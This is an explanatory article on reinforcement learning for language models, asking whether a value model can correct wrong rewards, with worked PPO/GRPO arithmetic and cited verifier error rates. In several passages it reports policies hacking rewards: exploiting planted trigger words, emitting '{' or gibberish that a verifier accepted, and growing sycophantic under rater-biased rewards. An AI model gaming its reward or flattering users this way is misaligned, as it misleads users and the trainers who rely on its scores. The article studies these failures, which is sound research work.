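# Can a value model correct errors in the reward signal?

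## Rewards, value models and advantages in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers first used the method widely to fit chatbots to human preferences, and they now also use it for mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. Rewards are often wrong, and a wrong reward adjusts the model in the wrong direction. Many training set-ups also include a second network, called the value model or critic, which predicts the reward from an unfinished answer. Some researchers think this network can compensate for errors in the rewards.

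### One response, from prompt to reward

Suppose a language model in training, called the policy, is given the prompt "What is 15% of 80?" It writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the policy computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the full response is the three tokens "24", "/" and "2". This is correct, since 24/2 is 12. Real responses run to thousands of tokens, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic short.

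A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check in which a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program has to treat equivalent answers, such as 24/2 and 12, as a match. A model-based reward comes from a reward model, a trained network that takes in the prompt and the response and returns a score. Developers need a reward model where no reference answer exists, for instance in open conversation. The program or network that decides whether an answer counts as correct is called the verifier.

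The choice of reward matters because a policy can find responses that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of how several research projects unfolded, attributes this choice to the developers' finding that neural reward models may lead to reward hacking in large training runs.

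Fixed checks can also give wrong scores, so we need to distinguish the true reward from the observed reward. The true reward is the score a response would get if someone judged it correctly by the standard the trainers care about. The observed reward is the score that training uses. In the example so far, both are 1 for "24/2".

In the simplest case, the reward arrives once, after the last token, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. The return, which is the total reward from a given token to the end of the response, is then 1 at all three tokens. Some implementations also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. The arithmetic below omits this penalty.

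### The value model and the advantage

The simplest update raises the probability of every sampled token in proportion to the return. This works on average but is very noisy. A success carries little information on a problem the policy solves nine times in ten, but much more on one it nearly always fails. A useful update therefore compares the return with the expected return.

The value model, which is usually about as large as the policy, estimates the expected return for each unfinished response. Its output is a single number $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt together with all tokens before token $t$. The expected return is the average over all the ways the current policy might finish the response from there.

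The value model is trained by ordinary regression. In the simplest version, each unfinished piece of a response gets the final reward as its target, and the optimiser reduces the squared difference between prediction and target. The pieces "24" and "24/" both get the target 1 from the response above. A response that stops at "24" is wrong, so it gives "24" the target 0. If three in ten continuations from "24" are correct, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.3.

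People confuse value models, also called critics, with reward models. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reward model stays fixed and scores the finished response, while the critic gives an estimate at every token and needs retraining after each batch because the policy whose results it predicts keeps changing. In the standard set-up, the critic's training targets come from the observed reward, so it has no separate access to the true reward.

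The advantage of a token is the expected return after choosing it minus the expected return before choosing it:

$$A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the average return after token $y_t$ is chosen. A positive advantage means that the token leads to a higher return, on average, than the policy's choices at that point. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For a whole response, the update is in the direction $\sum_t \hat{A}_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability for the token and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage.

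$V(s_t)$ is used here as a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the return to reduce variance without changing the expected update. The expected update stays the same because $V(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token. The same number is therefore subtracted whichever token comes next, and since the probabilities of the possible tokens must sum to one, the effects of subtracting it cancel on average. A bad value model used this way makes the updates noisier but does not bias them.

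### Generalized advantage estimation

Nobody knows $Q$ exactly, so the advantage has to be estimated, and most critic-based training uses a method from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They developed it for simulated walking robots. It starts from the change in the value model's prediction at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

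Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model training commonly sets to 1. After the last token the value is zero by convention. The advantage estimate, usually shortened to GAE, adds up these changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \, \delta_{t+k}$$

The setting $\lambda$ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 for the prompt alone, 0.3 after "24" (which looks like a wrong answer) and 0.8 after "24/". The reward is 1, which is correct, and $\gamma$ is 1.

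| Token | Value before it | δ | Advantage, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| "/" | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "2" | 0.8 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0.5, for example, the entry for "24" is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1.

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the return minus the value, which is 1 − 0.5 for "24", 1 − 0.3 for "/", and 1 − 0.8 for "2". At λ = 0, the estimate for "24" includes only the drop in the prediction from 0.5 to 0.3, not the final reward. Using the value model's later predictions in place of the observed return is called bootstrapping, and the advantage relies on it more as λ decreases.

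The two estimates for "24" have opposite signs, but both are defensible. If the prediction of 0.3 is accurate, then over many responses that begin with "24" the λ = 1 estimate is 0.5 three times in ten and −0.5 seven times in ten. Its average is −0.2, which λ = 0 gives from a single response. In that case "24" was a poor start, and this response recovered from it. Bootstrapping needs only one sample to get this average, but if the value model is wrong, its error enters the update and more samples will not remove it. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias worse than variance because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. The same dependence on the value model's predictions could also let the value model counteract a wrong reward.

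### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm that most early work on language models paired with a value model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several optimisation steps on the same batch of samples without wrecking the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

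$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the ends of the range. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a probability of 0.10 earns nothing further once its probability has passed 0.12. On seven simulated robotics tasks the version with this limit scored 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1; without any limit the score was −0.39.

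In each round of PPO on a language model, the policy writes a batch of responses, the verifier scores them, the value model makes a prediction at every token, and GAE turns the scores and predictions into advantages. The optimiser then updates the policy with the clipped objective and the value model by regression.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it, with two complaints about the critic: it is typically a second network of about the policy's size, with the memory and computing costs to match, and a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train predictions that are accurate at every token. GRPO has the policy answer each prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, every token gets

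$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If the policy answers the percentage question eight times and gets it right four times, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each token of the correct answer "24/2" therefore receives an advantage of 1, including the unpromising "24". If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

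PPO at λ = 1 and GRPO both compute the advantage as return minus baseline, except that GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two algorithms as opposite ends of one scale, from full reliance on the critic (PPO) to none (GRPO).

### Why critics went away and came back

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added an argument against value models that is specific to reasoning models. In a long response, the policy often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that open-source developers then largely abandoned value models.

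Value models, also called critics, have been unreliable in some experiments. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success rate of one fixed policy on mathematics problems, repeating the training ten times for each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied widely with the random seed. Pan and colleagues found that in the puzzle game Sokoban, the critic's predictions were worse than a constant prediction would have been for roughly the first 150 training steps.

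Long tasks gave researchers a reason to return to value models. An agent that works through dozens of tool calls takes a lot of computation to run even once, and GRPO can't learn from any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used a value model so that they needed only one attempt per prompt. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, their method reached 74.8%, against 70.8% for GRPO with the same clipping, and developers used it to train the open model GLM-5.2. The value model needed large-scale pretraining, two updates for each update of the policy, and frozen attention layers. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report that a carefully built value model with one response per prompt matches or beats a group baseline with sixteen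 when both use the same total number of responses.

The widest comparison, by Wei and colleagues, is less one-sided. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few responses. When each update used many, GRPO caught up, or overtook PPO if PPO bootstrapped heavily. For agents working in a computer terminal, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the compute, though each setting was run only once. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) shows that a model can also learn from one attempt without a critic. All of these results concern whether a value model makes learning more efficient or steadier when the rewards are taken as given.

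### Correction and smoothing

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) claims that a value model trained on partly wrong rewards can move the policy toward what the right rewards would have produced, once the value model is modified to filter out noise.

If the checker in the example accepted only the string "12", the response "24/2" would have an observed reward of 0 but a true reward of 1, which would make it a disagreement case. With the same predictions and λ = 1, the three advantages would be −0.5, −0.3 and −0.8, so the update would make a correct answer less likely.

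Correction means moving the value estimate or the policy update toward the true reward where the observed reward is wrong. In this case, the advantages would have to rise back toward 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. Smoothing means reducing the variance or speed of policy updates without bringing their expected direction closer to the true reward. For example, the advantages might shrink to a tenth of their size, and the policy would still unlearn a right answer, but more slowly. Smoothing can still be valuable because a run that would otherwise have collapsed may finish with a better benchmark score, so a better score could come from either correction or smoothing.

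## The kinds of error a reward signal makes

Some reward errors cancel out once enough scores come in, and others never do. To separate them, write the observed reward for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. The systematic bias $b(x,y)$ is the average error over many scorings of the same response to the same prompt. The random noise $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains, so it averages zero by definition. Suppose a language model acts as the judge and accepts a particular wrong answer three times in ten. The true reward is 0, $b$ is 0.3, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.7 when the judge accepts the answer and −0.3 when it doesn't.

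Many reward sources have no $\varepsilon$. A rule-based checker is normally a deterministic program, and a reward model with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time. The checker that accepts only the string "12" rejects "24/2" on every attempt, so $b$ is −1 and repeated scoring doesn't help. A reward model's errors can look random, with some scores a little too high and others a little too low for no visible reason, but they are still part of $b$.

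For $\varepsilon$ to exist, something in the scoring has to be random. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, they used random sampling for the models that write out long reasoning, so one answer could get different verdicts. They ran most of the other models without it. Experimenters also produce $\varepsilon$ on purpose by flipping rewards at random.

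### Random flips, wrong labels and biased features

With random flips, the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier of this kind with two rates: $\rho_0$ is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer (a false positive), and $\rho_1$ is the probability that it rejects a right one (a false negative). The average observed reward is then

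$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\, r^*$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Strictly speaking, these flips contain a $b$ of −0.2 for every right answer and +0.1 for every wrong one. Because $b$ is uniform within each group, it narrows the gap from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more on average. The order reverses only if the two rates add up to more than 1. Cai and colleagues, who use the rates to correct the policy update, acknowledge that real verifiers' errors depend on the content of the response, and treat the rates as averages.

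*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final score when training has a fixed budget. In one code-generation experiment it summarises, the false-positive and false-negative rates added up to 0.7, which left 30% of the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect code. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

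A wrong label is an error in the reference answer for one prompt. If the answer key gives 14 for 15% of 80, the checker rejects every response that ends in the correct answer, 12, and accepts every one that ends in 14, so the error is entirely systematic for that prompt. Across the dataset, though, the wrong labels may fall on unrelated prompts, in which case a network that hasn't memorised the prompts can't tell which labels are wrong. Such errors are common in some datasets. Gupta and Joshi give error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step mathematics solutions.

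Policies can tolerate many errors that cover whole prompts. Gupta and Joshi report a PPO experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 75.85% without flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, on programming tasks, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping just 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. GRPO's formula suggests one reason. When all eight answers to a prompt are right, flipping all their rewards leaves every advantage at zero, but flipping only one gives that answer an advantage of about −2.6.

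Wrong labels do more harm when they match the policy's own mistakes. If the answer key contains an absurd number, the policy will almost never produce it, so it learns nothing from that prompt. Pseudo-labels, which a model produces and no person checks, can do more harm. When they come from a majority vote, as in VRPO's experiments, a wrong label is the mistake that the voting model makes most often. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers used a model's own wrong answers as references. The damage grew with the share of such labels, reaching 9 points on MATH-500 when they made up the whole set, even though 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

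The remaining kind of error depends on a feature of the response, such as its length, format or agreement with the user. These errors are dangerous because training can make the feature more common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic tasks by planting errors in the verifier. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", the share stalled at 64.3%.

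The "python" rule did much less harm when it applied only some of the time. At 80%, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting the rule and learned almost as well as with clean rewards. At 50%, a wrong answer with the trigger word earns a reward only half the time, so a policy that solves most problems earns more by solving them. According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in accuracy follows the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the untrained policy already produces the trigger.

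### Measured error rates of verifiers

Huang and colleagues compared three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. They measured each checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepts, on the answers of a strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. $\rho_1$ is one minus recall. In a typical false negative, the model answered 45° to a geometry problem whose reference answer was π/4.

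The table adds rates that Gupta and Joshi cite for MATH-500 and for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics.

| Verifier | Answers tested | Right answers rejected (ρ1) | Wrong answers accepted (ρ0) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl rule checker | Four mathematics datasets | 8–22% | not given | Huang and colleagues |
| Qwen-Math rule checker | Four mathematics datasets | 5–14% | not given | Huang and colleagues |
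| Hugging Face rule checker | Four mathematics datasets | 5–12% | not given | Huang and colleagues |
| The same three | General science | 42–65% | not given | Huang and colleagues |
| A rule checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |
| A language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Right answers and artificially corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% | Gupta and Joshi |

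Rule-based checkers mostly reject too much. Model verifiers more often accept too much, though AceMath-7B-RM is an exception.

Huang and colleagues report precision of about 99% or more for the rule checkers on mathematics, but precision doesn't determine $\rho_0$. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, so it also depends on how often the policy is right, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 9% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 900 times in 1,000, the checker accepts 900 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and its precision is 99%. If the policy is right 500 times, the same checker accepts 500 right answers and 45 wrong ones, and its precision drops to about 92%.

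In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a common rule-based checker rejected were right. This is a share of the rejections, not of the right answers, although Cai and colleagues present it as a false-negative rate of 38%. If a policy gives 800 right answers in 1,000 and the checker rejects 250 answers, 96 of them right, the share is about 38% but the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$, is only 12%. During their training runs, Xu and colleagues found that false negatives made up about 20% of all responses. Early in training, the checker found no right answer for half of the prompts, but only 35% of prompts actually had none.

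Many of the errors come from trivial formatting. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers on reference answers rewritten without changing their meaning, and the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, often just a full stop or a line break after the answer. Models don't produce these rewrites as often as the test did, so the percentages aren't estimates of $\rho_1$ in training.

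Harder answer formats, such as matrices and piecewise functions, make rule checkers even less reliable. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 such answers on which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed, and human labels agreed with o3 on 94% of them. This shows which verifier to trust when they disagree, but not how often either one is wrong.

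Measured error rates also change as the policy changes. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a verifier working without a reference answer catches a smaller share of wrong answers as the model writing them gets stronger, falling from 68% to 17%.

A verifier can also do better on a fixed test and worse in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recover right answers that a rule checker had rejected, and its recall on such cases rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy trained with this verifier had learned to output a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. In a similar run, a verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning showed no such failure, and its rewards stayed within 0.004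 of GPT-4o's.

### How raters' preferences become sycophancy

For open conversation, the reward model usually learns from people, who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The model learns scores that reproduce these choices. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. If raters pick one response 60% of the time, the two scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4.

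Suppose a user writes "I think 15% of 80 is 15, right?" and raters compare a response that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. Suppose they pick the agreeable response 60% of the time, perhaps because it feels more supportive or because some of them share the misconception. The reward model then scores that response 0.4 higher, although its true reward is lower. A model that learns from such scores to endorse users' false beliefs is sycophantic.

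In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a learned reward favours agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can tilt the reward that way, so they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each such pair and average them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, the reward favours agreement on average if and only if the mean log-odds is positive. A majority of votes for agreement doesn't guarantee this. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the mean log-odds is about −0.1 and the reward slightly favours correction.

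Optimisation then amplifies the tilt. Training typically maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more pressure toward high rewards. If $g$ is 1 for a response that endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, the rate of sycophancy changes by

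$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

with the covariance and the average on the right taken over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$. Under light pressure, this reduces to a comparison of average rewards: sycophancy grows if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones.

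Suppose the starting model agrees with the mistake in 30% of its responses, and every agreeing response scores 0.4 higher than every correcting one. At $\beta = 1$ that share rises to 39%, and at $\beta = 5$ to 76%. When $\beta$ is large, agreement can increase even if correcting responses score higher on average, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh that difference.

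Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They added a mistaken belief or some pushback from the user to factual questions, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As predicted, drawing more responses increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The 30–40% figure comes from prompts with planted mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary conversations.

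Collecting more ratings helps only with some rater errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress or distress at work may change what raters prefer. If the effect varies from rater to rater with no shared direction, it averages out over many labels. If poor working conditions push most raters the same way, averaging doesn't remove the effect, and the reward model learns it. This is a hypothesis, and they propose a way to test it but have no measurements yet. Once developers freeze the reward model, the distinction no longer matters for the policy, because even noise that more labels would have removed is now part of $b$. The reward model repeats that error every time it scores the same response.

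### False positives in process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which gives it more chances to be wrong. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen-PRM-7B recognises 95.36% of correct steps but only 30.66% of wrong ones. The paper traces this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a solution can contain many good steps before its first mistake. A model trained on such data to label each step separately tends to overrate plausible mistakes. Another model in the comparison, GenPRM-7B, has the opposite bias, recognising 73.92% of wrong steps but only 52.25% of correct ones.

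Agrawal and colleagues also show why false positives can be worse than false negatives in best-of-N selection. Suppose the policy is right with probability $p$, and a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction $\rho_0$ of wrong ones. With many responses to choose from, the chance of selecting a right one approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\rho_0}$$

Suppose half of a model's responses are right ($p = 0.5$), and the verifier accepts every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones ($\rho_0 = 0.2$). An accepted response then has an 83% chance of being right, and drawing more responses can't raise it. If the verifier instead rejects 20% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, the chance of getting an accepted, right answer approaches 100% as more responses are drawn, and the errors only increase the number of responses needed.

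The evidence from training is less clear. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained a model on programming tasks with each of two language models as the judge, and the best validation rewards were 0.704 and 0.871. The paper cautions that this comparison doesn't show that false positives are inherently more harmful, because each judge scored a different policy's outputs.

### When the same error is noise or bias

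One of the checkers in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference answer. Xin gave it 1,287 answers that differed from the reference by 1, and it accepted 16.0% of them. It accepted every one whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest, because 1 is exactly 0.01% of 10,000. A learner given only the fact that an answer is off by 1 can do no better than predict a reward of 0.16, and the remaining variation looks like noise. If it is also given the size of the reference answer, it can predict the reward exactly.

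More generally, if $z$ is all the information available to a learner, the systematic part of the error is $\mathbb{E}[\tilde r - r^* \mid z]$, and the remainder acts as noise. A value model is given the prompt and the response so far, but usually not the reference answer. For the question "How many seconds are there in a day?", it could in principle infer from the prompt that the answer is above 10,000 and learn that this checker will accept 86,401. If a problem's answer could be 50 or 50,000, it can't predict whether the checker will accept an answer that is off by one until the response has worked out the rough size. The same error can therefore act as noise at the first token and become systematic by the last.

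## What a value model learns from wrong rewards

A value model trained by squared error converges to the average observed reward, whether or not that average is close to the true reward. To see why, take one unfinished response $s$. The policy can finish it in many ways, so the observed reward $\tilde r$ at the end varies. If the value model predicts the number $v$, its expected squared error is

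$$\mathbb{E}[(v-\tilde r)^2 \mid s] = \mathrm{Var}(\tilde r \mid s) + (v - \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid s])^2$$

The variance doesn't depend on $v$, so the best prediction makes the other term zero, which means $v = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid s]$. Writing the observed reward as $r^* + b + \varepsilon$ then gives

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r^* \mid s] + \mathbb{E}[b \mid s]$$

The value model learns the systematic bias $b$, averaged over the ways the current policy might finish the response, but not the random noise $\varepsilon$, because the noise averages to zero for every response.

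Suppose the checker accepts only the string "12" and the policy has written "24/". In the earlier example, the true chance of success at this point was 0.8. If every correct continuation ends in "24/2", the checker rejects them all, and the value model's prediction falls toward 0. At 0, the prediction fits its training target perfectly but is 0.8 below the true chance of success.

Many implementations train the value model partly on its own predictions at later tokens instead of the final reward alone. Ideally the result is the same, because the expected observed reward now is the average of the expected observed rewards after each possible next token. The observed reward at the end is still the only training signal that comes from outside the value model.

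The value model filters out the noise only if it effectively averages many rewards. In a long response, the exact text up to a given token rarely occurs twice, so a large network could fit the single reward it received there, including its noise. Averaging therefore depends on the network making similar predictions for similar unfinished responses.

### Constant flip rates

Random flips with fixed rates give a simple formula. Let $p$ be the true chance that the policy finishes $s$ correctly. A right answer earns a reward with probability $1-\rho_1$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho_0$, so the value model converges to

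$$V(s) = p(1-\rho_1) + (1-p)\rho_0 = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,p$$

With $\rho_0 = 0.1$ and $\rho_1 = 0.2$, an unfinished response with a true chance of 0.7 gets a value of 0.59, and one with a true chance of 0.3 gets 0.31. The better one still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.28. The value is too high when $p$ is below one third and too low when $p$ is above it.

Anyone who knew both flip rates could undo this scaling, but the rates can't be determined from the rewards. A value of 0.59 is equally consistent with a true chance of 0.7 under these flip rates and a true chance of 0.59 under a perfect verifier.

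The ranking is unchanged because the error rates are the same everywhere. Cai and colleagues, whose model of verifier errors underlies the formula, also assume that, given whether an answer is right, the chance of a flip doesn't depend on how the policy sampled it. Errors that depend on content can reverse the ranking. Suppose a geometry problem has the reference answer π/4 and the checker rejects 45°. One unfinished solution works in degrees and has a 90% chance of ending up right, while another works in radians and has a 40% chance. If the checker makes no other errors, the value model converges to 0 for the better solution and 0.4 for the worse one.

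*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a ranking that is optimal for the corrupted labels is also optimal for the clean ones, provided the content-dependent errors belong to one restricted family and their total rate stays within a bound. A checker that rejects every answer in degrees can break such a bound, because its error rate on the correct ones is 100%.

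### What larger batches can fix

More data should help with the noise, which averages out, but not with the bias. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* on 250 small, randomly generated decision problems that could be solved exactly. For each problem, they used a rule to decide whether adding a certain bonus to the reward would improve the policy, based on advantage estimates to which they had added artificial critic errors.

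When the errors were random, increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 samples raised the share of correct decisions from 87.3% to 95.5% and reduced the share that added a harmful bonus from 6.8% to 2.5%. After the researchers added a systematic error in favour of the bonus, half as large as a typical advantage, 47.3% of decisions were harmful with the small batch and 49.2% with the large one.

A stricter rule, which added the bonus only when its estimated benefit was at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, made the effect of batch size worse. With the systematic error, the rule's share of harmful decisions rose from 31.5% to 44.1% as the batch grew. More samples shrink the standard error but don't remove the systematic error, so a wrong estimate passes the threshold more often. A large error in the opposite direction eliminated harmful bonuses, but only because the rule then rejected the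 helpful ones too.

Pham and colleagues put the errors in by hand, so their simulation doesn't show that a critic trained on wrong rewards would acquire them. The regression argument is the reason to expect that it would. The simulation shows that a larger sample helps little once there is a systematic error. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that change continuously over time, where a larger batch reduces sampling variability but doesn't remove the error caused by an inaccurate value function.

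### Why rewards alone can't identify the truth

The argument against correction is that the value model's training data contain only prompts, responses and observed rewards, and that many combinations of true reward and bias would have produced exactly the same data. If both claims are true, nothing in the data favours the correct combination over the others.

The second premise is easy to check from the formula for the observed reward. The data can determine at most the sum $r^* + b$ for each response, so any true reward function fits the data if the bias makes up the difference. If the checker always gives "24/2" a reward of 0, the answer could be right and the checker biased by −1, or the answer could be wrong and the checker accurate.

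*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a theorem about how well any agent can do. An agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function converts the true reward into the observed one. Every such world has a mirror world in which a state with true reward $r$ has true reward $1-r$ instead, and a different corruption function keeps the observed rewards the same.

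An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$ over $t$ steps, so earning more in one means earning less in the other. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent earns than one that knows the truth. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

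For a language model, the opposite of a perfect checker is one that accepts every wrong answer and rejects every correct one. People would dismiss that possibility at once because they know mathematics, but the reward data don't contain that knowledge.

Everitt and colleagues also consider limited corruption, assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward, and tries to maximise the true reward, can have almost the highest possible worst-case regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 of reward per step on a scale from 0 to 1.

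Two corrupt states are enough for this result. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best given its initial beliefs. Its observations also fit a world where that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest observed reward has a true reward of 1. The agent does badly in that world, even though it suspects corruption and reasons correctly from its beliefs.

These are worst-case results. An agent whose initial beliefs match the errors that occur can do much better, so the theorems don't rule out correction in practice. They do show that correction requires something besides the observed rewards, such as a sound assumption about which errors are likely.

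### What a reward model passes on

The same limit applies when the reward comes from a reward model. Developers train the reward model on people's preferences, freeze it, and train the value model on its scores. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (ICLR 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that no new preference data are added after the reward model is finished. They conclude that this two-step procedure is "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly on the preferences.

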